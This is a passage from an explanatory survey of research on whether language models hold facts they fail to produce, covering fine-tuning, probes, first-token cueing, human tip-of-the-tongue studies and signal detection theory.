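Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, can also make a model worse at producing answers while barely affecting its ability to recognise them. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. On TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia, the share of outputs that exactly matched an accepted answer then fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while scores on multiple-choice tests of other subjects barely changed. When they tested the same facts in both formats, scores on open answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8% and multiple-choice scores were nearly unchanged.

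Much of this apparent damage to recall was damage to the form of the answer. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3% of cases, the main problem was that the new output was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers, so most of these failures were in reporting the answers rather than retrieving them. The medical training had rewarded the model for choosing an option and then explaining it, which probably helped with multiple-choice questions and made short answers less likely.

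A missing answer may also be among the tokens that had a high probability but did not come first. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, using questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. For Llama-3-8B, the most likely token matched the right answer on 17.2% of questions, and at least one of the top five matched on 57.9%.

The matching rule was loose, however. Three consecutive characters in common counted as a match, so "the" would match "Netherlands". A model that knew only that the answer was a city in Washington state might also get "Olympia" into its top five by favouring likely cities.

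Tao and colleagues got firmer evidence from a second experiment, in which they blocked the tokens for "unsure", a response the prompt had allowed. On popular DBpedia subjects, correct answers rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. The models could therefore produce some correct answers they had not given before, but far fewer than the top-five figure suggests.

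### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A better recognition test would compare right answers with many wrong ones of the same kind. The pairwise measure of knowledge in *Inside-Out* does this. In symbols, Gekhman and colleagues compute, for a question *q*,

K(q) = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs),

where *a* is a correct answer, *b* is an incorrect one, and *S* is a score for how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose two correct wordings score 0.7 and 0.3, and three wrong answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wording with 0.7 beats all three wrong answers and the one with 0.3 beats two, so K is 5/6. Random scores would average one half. K reaches 1, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as full knowledge, only if every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

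External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Their internal score was the output of a linear probe on the hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score yields a higher average K than the best external score, by a statistically significant margin.

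One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the model's own judgements in five, and the probe in all eight.

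The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, all of which are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and had another model grade them. The sample lacked the reference answer for 64% of questions, so they added it.

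The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, as it would be if K rose from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because its judgements of proposed answers did much better than its generation probabilities, so there was a generation–verification gap even within the external scores.

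### Right answers that never came out

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never generated it. In a stricter count, Gekhman and colleagues found that 7.2% of the questions met three conditions: no correct wording appeared in the sample, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly.

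This is unlikely to be luck. On the questions about spouses, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, so random scores would rarely put the right one first. The probe's scores cannot simply reflect the generation probabilities either, because those were tiny for the missing answers.

Knowledge of this kind is hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the sampled answer with the highest probe score, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer, but the probe can only choose from answers the model generates.

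### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed because of what those examples taught it rather than what the model had stored. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows this risk. It sorts user requests into eight classes, based on whether a request needs outside information, needs processing, and changes anything in the world. Probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests identified the class 92.5–94.8% of the time. The models themselves did much worse at naming the class after seeing four examples. The probes had 400 times as many examples, so the extra training may explain part of the gap.

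Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests. On requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text classifier by at least about 20 percentage points. The classes were therefore easier to learn from the hidden states than from the text, but the probes may have learned during training to sort requests in a way the models never did.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those. The model cannot have learned arbitrary labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They define

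selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The larger probe could memorise almost any labels, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, also notes that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited irrelevant features.

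The random labels used in control tasks may not isolate the probe's contribution as cleanly as Hewitt and Liang assumed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although a different test suggested that it was highly selective. High selectivity also doesn't establish that a probe detects correctness, because a probe that has memorised nothing may still be detecting another property that often accompanies right answers.

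Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on separate questions, which keeps it from supplying answers that it saw in training. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the training set barely changed performance, which suggests that the probe had learned something general. It may have learned to recognise correct answers, or only plausible ones, for example by picking up that Icelanders tend to marry people with Icelandic names.

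### Plausible answers and easy questions

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured the role of plausibility in a logic task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, sets of premises and asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed. Half of them did. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe trained on other arguments separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. This means the probe had a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, compared with 50% for guessing.

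When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82. Validity can't be judged without the premises, so much of the signal came from how the conclusion sounded. In the hardest cases, where the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one in different roles, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises but fell to 0.59 without them. The hidden states therefore contained some real information about validity.

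The model's output probabilities also contained most of the information the probe found. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, but the score for "yes" was always higher. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than this ranking's in the smallest model, but only about 0.01 higher in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, but a strong bias towards one answer hides it.

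That explanation does not account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, because a constant bias towards "yes" raises the scores of all answers without changing their order, and K depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's own judgements among the external scores.

Another result from Villuri and colleagues raises more doubt about *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Many wrong conclusions were fragments, which made them easy to spot.

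The form of a name gives fewer clues about whether it is correct, but the reference answers in *Inside-Out* are tidy database entries. The probe's correct training examples matched such entries exactly, while its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes outputs more erratic. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from differences in how the answers are written. A classifier given only the questions and answers would show how much.

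A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might also be detecting easy questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states. Across full sets of questions, this usually worked about as well as using the model's own hidden states. One reason is that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

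On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own hidden states did about 5% better. On mathematics they had no advantage. A small part of the signal for facts is therefore specific to the model. *Inside-Out* is less exposed to this problem because each pair contains two answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot distinguish them.

### Looking for truth without labels

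If labels can teach a probe the task, one remedy is to train it without any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made an early attempt. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training minimised

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

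The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is smallest when one of them is zero, which stops the probe from assigning one half to every statement.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right an average of 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, misleading examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

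Other properties besides truth have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe could satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Probes that had distinguished positive from negative reviews fell to chance at that task, and many had learned to detect the added word instead.

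In another experiment, the probes detected the opinion of a character named Alice, when the researchers wanted to know what was true. This resembles the human simulator in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, whose answers also match what someone believes rather than what is true.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even when a probe detects the right property, the representation it reads may not affect the model's answers. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

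Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to identify the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe identified the correct option more often than the model did. According to Villuri and colleagues, Park, Pyun and Jo then altered the model's hidden states as it answered, to bring its predictions into line with its knowledge.

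If such a change improves the answers, the altered hidden states can influence the output. But the model might normally ignore the information that the first probe found, and the intervention might only pass that probe's prediction into the answer. Removing the information would test more directly whether the model uses it, since answers that depend on it should get worse. This test can also mislead, because a model may hold the same information in several places and a crude change can damage unrelated abilities.

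*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from a model's thinking into attempts to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. States from early in the thinking worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B. The copied states affected the answers, but they came from a model that had already been working on the problem, so a successful copy does not show that the answer was available before the thinking began.

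## Tip-of-the-tongue states and the effect of a partial cue

A recognition test shows people the complete answer, so they may pick it just because it sounds plausible. With a partial cue, such as the first letter, they still have to produce the rest. Much of what psychologists know about partial cues comes from people with a word on the tip of their tongue, who feel sure they know it but can't say it.

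### Knowing part of a word

*The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966) reported the first systematic experiment on tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "apse", "nepotism" and "sampan". Students were in a tip-of-the-tongue state if they could not think of the word but felt sure that they knew it and that it was about to come back to them. They then filled in a form that asked for the word's first letter, its number of syllables, and any words of similar sound or meaning that came to mind. Students who knew the word at once, or did not know it at all, waited.

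The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill could check the guesses in 233 of them, because the student either recalled the word or recognised it when the researchers read it out. The students gave the right number of syllables 57% of the time. Brown and McNeill report the same figure for the first letter, but the counts in their breakdown come to 117 out of 233, or 50%.

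The definition of "sextant", a navigational instrument for measuring angles, put nine students in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Some thought of words with related meanings, such as "compass" and "astrolabe", and some thought of words that sounded similar, such as "secant" and "sextet". Across all the definitions, 49% of the similar-sounding words began with the right letter, compared with 8% of the words related in meaning.

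A definition can give clues to a word's form, since medical terms tend to be long and animal names short. *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* (Koriat and Lieblich, 1974) therefore had people guess even when they did not know the word. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state named the first letter correctly 71% of the time, compared with 10% for people who did not know the word. They gave the correct number of syllables 80% of the time, compared with 38%, so guessing explains a good part of the success with syllables but little of the success with letters. Koriat and Lieblich also found some correct partial information outside tip-of-the-tongue states, so people can have stored information about a word without the feeling.

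In 138 of Brown and McNeill's 233 cases, the only evidence that students knew the word is that they said they recognised it when they heard it. In the other 95, they recalled the word without help, and 62% of their earlier guesses at the first letter had been right, compared with 42% in the 138 cases. Brown and McNeill suggested reading out an invented word such as "sekrant" as a further check, but did not try it. Someone who had stored only fragments of "sextant" might accept the invented word, while someone who had stored the whole word should reject it.

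### Weak links and blocking words

Psychologists have two main explanations for tip-of-the-tongue states. According to the transmission deficit model, the person has found the right word in memory, but the links from that word to its sounds are too weak for the person to recall all of the sounds. These links weaken when a word goes unused and as people age. According to the blocking account, another word comes to mind first and prevents the person from recalling the right one.

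Saying a similar-sounding word should make tip-of-the-tongue states less common if weak links cause them, because it strengthens those links, but more common if blocking causes them, because it adds another blocker. Experiments in the late 1980s seemed to favour blocking. In one, according to Brown, definitions led to tip-of-the-tongue states 12–13% of the time when the experimenter added a similar-sounding word, and 7–8% of the time otherwise. But two later studies traced the difference to the definitions, because those assigned to the similar-sounding words produced more of these states whatever word came with them.

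*Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* (James and Burke, 2000) tested the two predictions by asking 18 young and 18 older adults 80 general-knowledge questions. Whenever someone could not answer, they read ten words aloud, supposedly to rate how hard each was to pronounce, and then tried the question again. For half the questions, five of the ten words shared sounds with the answer, such as "truncate", "indigent" and "abstract" for "abdicate".

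| First response | Age group | Later correct, unrelated words | Later correct, related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the tongue | Young | 47.5% | 69.7% |
| Tip of the tongue | Older | 57.8% | 73.6% |
| Don't know | Young | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Don't know | Older | 8.4% | 7.3% |

The related words helped people who had the answer on the tip of their tongue but not those who had said "don't know", as expected if the sounds help people retrieve a word they have stored. No one reported using the lists as hints, and some thought the words were there to confuse them. James and Burke contrast this with a 1977 experiment in which people knew a word might rhyme with the answer. The rhyme then helped equally whether or not they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, probably because they used it to guess.

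Most of the shared sounds in James and Burke's lists were not at the start of the answer, so their results do not show that the first sound helps more than the others. They cite a later experiment in which words that shared the first syllable helped more than words that shared a middle or final one, and several earlier experiments in which initial letters helped people recall the answer. Blocking may still prolong the state, since people take longer to find a word when a wrong one keeps coming back. However, the wrong word may keep coming back because they cannot reach the right one.

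### Starting the answer for the model

*On the Tip of the Tongue* describes a similar experiment on language models, called First-Token Cueing. Suppose a model splits "Oasis" into the tokens "O" and "asis". The researchers give it the Boardwalk question with five worked examples and an instruction to answer directly. They place "O" at the start of the response, as if the model had already written it, and let the model continue, always taking the most likely next token. Another model then grades the whole response. For comparison, the researchers record the model's answer to the same prompt without the cue. The cue comes from the answer key, so the method can diagnose errors but cannot prevent them in ordinary use.

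When the correct answer is a single token, the cue is the answer. The main results therefore cover only answers of two or more tokens, which excludes about a tenth of the English questions. (Even with the full answer in place, models sometimes spoil it by carrying on. Llama-3.1-8B turned "Cow" into "Cowpox".)

The researchers tested 16 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on about 12,000 questions from three English collections. The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors. It also made some correct answers wrong, but for every model it corrected far more answers than that.

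| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 85.0% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 48.4% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models. Lenient grading does not explain the gains. One of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with the grader on 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected a right answer.

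### Uncertainty at the first token

The first token matters because the model is usually least certain there. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible next token. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0, and one that is evenly split between four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

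In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then fell sharply. Some fall is inevitable, since a first token like "Oa" leaves few possible continuations. But entropy at the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, the AUC for first-token entropy was between 0.63 and 0.83.

The researchers also looked for the shortest opening of the correct answer that would fix each error. For Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the errors fixed this way needed only the first token. This count favours the first token, because every error it can fix is counted there, even if a longer opening would fix it too. The result still shows that the model can often complete an answer it failed to start.

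In a second test, with questions in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, the cue raised accuracy in all 112 combinations of model and language. The gains were largest in English and Spanish. Qwen-2.5 72B gained 18.3 percentage points in English but 3.7 in Russian and 5.4 in Arabic. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the first token is often a single character, and one Cyrillic letter gives little information about an answer.

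*On the Tip of the Tongue* links this pattern to encoding specificity, on the grounds that a cue helps more when it specifies the target more closely. But encoding specificity concerns how well a cue matches what a person learned, not how many answers it rules out. A longer cue also reveals more of the answer, so guessing could explain the differences between languages just as well.

### Whether the cue gives the answer away

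Anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. So when a model corrects an error after such a cue, the correction is weak evidence that it had stored the answer.

Several controls show that not just any start to the response helps. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average, because the model had to continue from an unrelated fragment. In two Llama models, starting with the model's own most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point in Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the cue therefore matters, but the results would look the same if the model were only guessing, since a guesser would also be helped by a right letter and misled by a wrong one.

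In 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, the correct start was already among the model's leading candidates, the tokens that together held 95% of the probability. The cue fixed 54% of these errors, mostly by deciding between answers that already had a real chance. For example, a model might start with "The" when "Oasis" was nearly as likely. The cue also fixed 40% of the errors in which the correct start was not a leading candidate. Guessing is a bigger concern for this second group, because the cue supplies a start that the model was unlikely to produce.

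If the cue worked by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer begins with it. The researchers tested this on questions where the right start was not a leading candidate. They compared the results with the cue to the best result the two Llama models could have reached from their own candidates. Cues that fitted only one answer in the collection beat that result by about 8 points, while cues shared by 2 to 20 answers beat it by 10 to 16 points. This is evidence against simple leakage, though not strong evidence, because answers that share a first token may belong to unrelated questions, so only one of them makes sense for the question at hand.

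### Comparison with the model's own reasoning

The researchers then checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times, and counted an error as solvable if any attempt ended in the right answer.

| Model | All errors solved by reasoning | Cue-corrected errors solved by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59% | 77% |
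| Llama-3.1 70B | 47% | 62% |

The cue and the reasoning thus tend to fix the same errors. The overlap would be convincing if success in one of 16 attempts showed that a model had stored the fact, but guessing could also produce it. A model choosing blindly among four plausible cities would hit the right one at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99%.

With 20 plausible cities, the probability of guessing the right one at least once in 16 attempts is still 56%. When a question has few plausible answers, the right one is easy to guess from its first letter or within 16 attempts, so the two methods would agree on such questions even if the model knew nothing. Calderon and colleagues' pass mark and separate storage test are stricter.

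The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that reasoning could solve, and 27–34% of those it could not. In James and Burke's experiment, related sounds gave almost no help after people answered "don't know". The models may have stored some of the facts they failed to produce in 16 attempts. But the cue corrected about 30% of these errors without other evidence that the models knew the answers, which suggests that many of the corrections were guesses from the cue.

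### Right and wrong starts of equal probability

The best control in *On the Tip of the Tongue* compares giving a model the correct first token of an answer with giving it a wrong one that carries a similar amount of information. The researchers paired questions with the same kind of answer, such as two places or two people, and swapped the first tokens. For example, they might pair a question about the host of the 1900 Olympics with one about the host in 1948, and start each answer once with the beginning of "Paris" and once with the beginning of "London". Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, so any general advantage of the token itself cancels out.

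The researchers used only questions where the right start to the answer was not a leading candidate. In the main comparison, the model's original probabilities for the right and wrong starts differed by a factor of no more than about 2.7. If the cue only narrows the options, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. They measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence.

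Llama-3.1 8B continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 66.7% of questions, Llama-3.1 70B on 65.0%, Qwen-2.5 7B on 64.2% and Gemma-3 12B on 60.0%. Chance would give 50%. The models changed their original answers at about the same rate after either start, so switching was not a sign of knowledge.

This is the strongest evidence that some of the corrected errors involve stored information, and it serves a similar purpose to the invented words that Brown and McNeill proposed. But a preference on 60–67% of questions is modest, and two starts matched by type and probability may still differ in other ways that matter. If a question asks for a Japanese novelist, a model that has learned only what Japanese names usually look like may continue the right start more smoothly than the start of a Spanish name, even if both starts had the same low probability. The preference persisted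 in Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers matched narrower types, such as cities with cities, but those types do not include nationality.

A model that can recognise the right start to an answer may still be unable to find it. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B generate 36 candidate answers per question, one from the most probable first token beginning with each letter and digit. The candidates included a correct answer for 64.2% of questions. But selecting the candidate the model gave the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%, a slightly smaller gain than a standard search method achieved.

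On questions where the model had begun with the wrong character, its confidence in the right one was higher than the median for the other 35 candidates 82.7% of the time, but higher than its confidence in the wrong character it had chosen only 39.9% of the time. A model that always takes the most probable token can start wrongly only if a wrong token is ahead. So although this pattern may resemble blocking in people, where a strong wrong answer beats a weaker right one, it is little evidence for which account of human memory applies to models.

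We don't yet know how many of the corrected errors are real failures to recall a stored fact. One way to find out would be to first test whether the model has stored each fact, using a method such as Calderon and colleagues', and then give the first-token cue. If the cue corrected many answers about facts that had failed the storage test, guessing would explain most of its effect. The experiments also cover only short factual answers from older open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about how current frontier models fail.

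### From a description to a name

First-Token Cueing looks only at outputs. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for information about a name inside three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) as they read descriptions that did not contain the name. The study used 200 everyday nouns, each with a description and a paraphrase written by AI agents and, in most cases, a dictionary definition.

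The study compared a model's hidden state after a description with its hidden state after the name itself, and ranked the right name among ten others that were about equally familiar to the model. The score was 1 if the right name ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random ranking would give an average of 0.27. At the best layer, the averages were between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the model and the type of description.

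To test whether this information could affect the output, Cárdenas Piepereit copied hidden states from the description into a prompt with no useful description and measured how much more likely the right name became. The gain was large compared with copying from an unrelated description, but this was almost guaranteed, because copying the states at every word comes close to copying the description itself. The gain was much smaller compared with copying from descriptions of similar objects, and it nearly vanished when only the state at the last position was copied from halfway through the network. A third method, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt to see what name the model produces, gave results close to chance.

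All nine combinations of model and description passed the study's planned test, which required the copying experiment and at least one of the other two measures to agree. This supports the narrow conclusion that these models' hidden states contain some information about the name before the models produce it.

The closest parallel to a tip-of-the-tongue state occurs when a model fails to name an object but picks the correct description from four options. This happened for 65 objects in Qwen, 33 in SmolLM2 and 39 in Phi-3. Cárdenas Piepereit matched as many of these objects as possible with similar ones that the model had named, and tested whether the model's hidden states for a description and its paraphrase were as similar when naming failed as when it succeeded.

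In Phi-3, the match was about as good when naming failed as when it succeeded, within the margin set in advance. In SmolLM2 it was worse when naming failed (0.78, against 0.93 for named objects), but this result did not hold up in further checks. Qwen had only 15 usable pairs, too few to draw a conclusion. The copying experiment measures the name itself, which this comparison does not, and in all three models copying gave smaller gains over unrelated descriptions when naming had failed. Name information therefore seems weaker in these cases but not absent, which fits partial knowledge better than a complete name that the model cannot produce.

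### Where the comparison with people ends

Brown and McNeill's students often knew the first letter of a word but still could not recall the whole word. In the cueing experiments, by contrast, models often complete an answer once they have its first token. The cues also differ because a token is a piece of text rather than a sound, and it may be one letter or a whole word, depending on how the model's tokenizer splits the answer. Cárdenas Piepereit planned to give the small models first letters and first syllables as hints, with wrong letters as controls, but did not run those tests. The study provides no evidence that a model that fails to name something has access to part of the name.

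The larger difference is that neither model study measures a feeling of knowing or a stand-in for one, such as a model's prediction, before it sees a cue, that it will be able to complete the answer. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) describes a tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. James and Burke could separate people who had that feeling from people who did not, and their cue helped only the first group. Entropy at the first token shows that a model is uncertain, but it can be high both when the model has nearly retrieved a name and when it has stored nothing.

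## Sensitivity, response bias and the decision to answer

A model that leaves a question unanswered may have little evidence for any answer, or it may have good evidence but a high threshold for answering. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities since the 1950s. They first applied it to people listening or watching for faint signals.

### Two distributions and a threshold

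Suppose a judge reads statements and calls each one true or false. The judge's evidence for each statement is a single number that tends to be higher for true statements. The numbers for true and false statements overlap, because some false statements sound convincing and some true ones do not. The judge says "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold *k*.

In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in each group of statements, true and false, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is the unit of measurement and the average false statement is at 0, the average true statement is at d′, the judge's sensitivity.

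The hit rate H is the share of true statements that the judge calls true. The false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that the judge calls true. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Since the threshold lies *k* above the average false statement, z(F) = −k. Measured from the average true statement, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

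d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates,

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to say "true", and a negative c means the opposite. Here are two imaginary models that judge equal numbers of true and false statements:

| | Balanced model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
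| Hit rate H | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| z(H), z(F) | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% |

The models distinguish true from false equally well. The cautious one could gain 10 points of accuracy by lowering its threshold, without learning anything.

Whether it should do so depends on the statements it will meet. If both kinds of error cost the same and a share *p* of statements are true, the best criterion is

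c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

With a d′ of 2, a criterion of 1 is ideal when about 12% of the statements are true.

Real models can differ in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model calls an external tool when it needs one. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi called one on most examples, including many where it should not have.

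### ROC curves and forced choice

Moving the threshold changes H and F together. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The two imaginary models lie at different points on the same curve. The area under the curve is the AUC used earlier for probes, which is the chance that a random true statement has more evidence than a random false one. With two bell curves of equal width, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 92%.

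The whole curve is especially useful when a model hardly varies its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, which made H and F almost useless. Laubrock therefore used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, which still varied from text to text.

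The curve also shows when the two distributions have unequal spreads, which can make the simple formula for d′ misleading. Suppose the evidence for true statements has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.75. The formula gives a d′ of 1.57 with the threshold at 1 and 2.0 with the threshold at 2, so moving the threshold looks like a gain in sensitivity. Measurements in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) suggest that this matters for language models. The ratio of the two spreads was between 0.52 and 0.84 in three models, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition.

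A forced choice, in which the judge sees a true and a false statement and picks the true one, also reduces bias. A general readiness to say "true" favors both statements equally, so it cancels out. A judge with a d′ of 2 picks correctly 92% of the time.

But a preference for one position does not cancel out. If the first option gets a bonus of 2 units, this judge is right 99.8% of the time when the true statement comes first and 50% when it comes second, or about 75% overall. Alternating the order reveals the bias but does not restore the lost accuracy. Order can matter just as much when a question names two possible answers. Before post-training, OLMo 2 labeled 89% of Laubrock's short chat messages "AI" with the options in one order and 0% in the other. Laubrock averaged each text's graded preference over both orders to remove the effect.

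### Forced and free answers in people

A feeling of knowing is the sense that one knows an answer one cannot recall at the moment. Joseph Hart published the standard test of it in 1965. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions. For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer, and then they take a multiple-choice test. If they choose correctly more often on the questions where they predicted they would recognise the answer than on the others, the feeling carries information about what they have stored in memory. The test compares the two sets of questions because guessing raises the score on both.

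Signal detection theory also applies when people judge whether they know an answer. A hit is a "yes, I know it" followed by a right choice, and a false alarm is a "yes" followed by a wrong one. Psychologists call sensitivity measured this way type-2 sensitivity, because people are judging their own answers rather than the outside world.

Koriat and Goldsmith compare forced reporting, where people must answer, with free reporting, where they may decline. They measure memory by the share of forced answers that are right, and monitoring by how well people's confidence separates those right answers from the wrong ones. They measure caution by how confident people need to be before they choose to answer in free reporting.

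In their test described earlier, people who could decline answered about half the questions. If memory was equally good in both conditions, only about 18% of the answers they held back would have been right, so declining mostly prevented errors, though it also hid some knowledge.

### Models that withhold answers

The closest parallel with language models comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the forced test it had to pick one of the four, and in the free test it could also decline to answer by choosing a fifth option.

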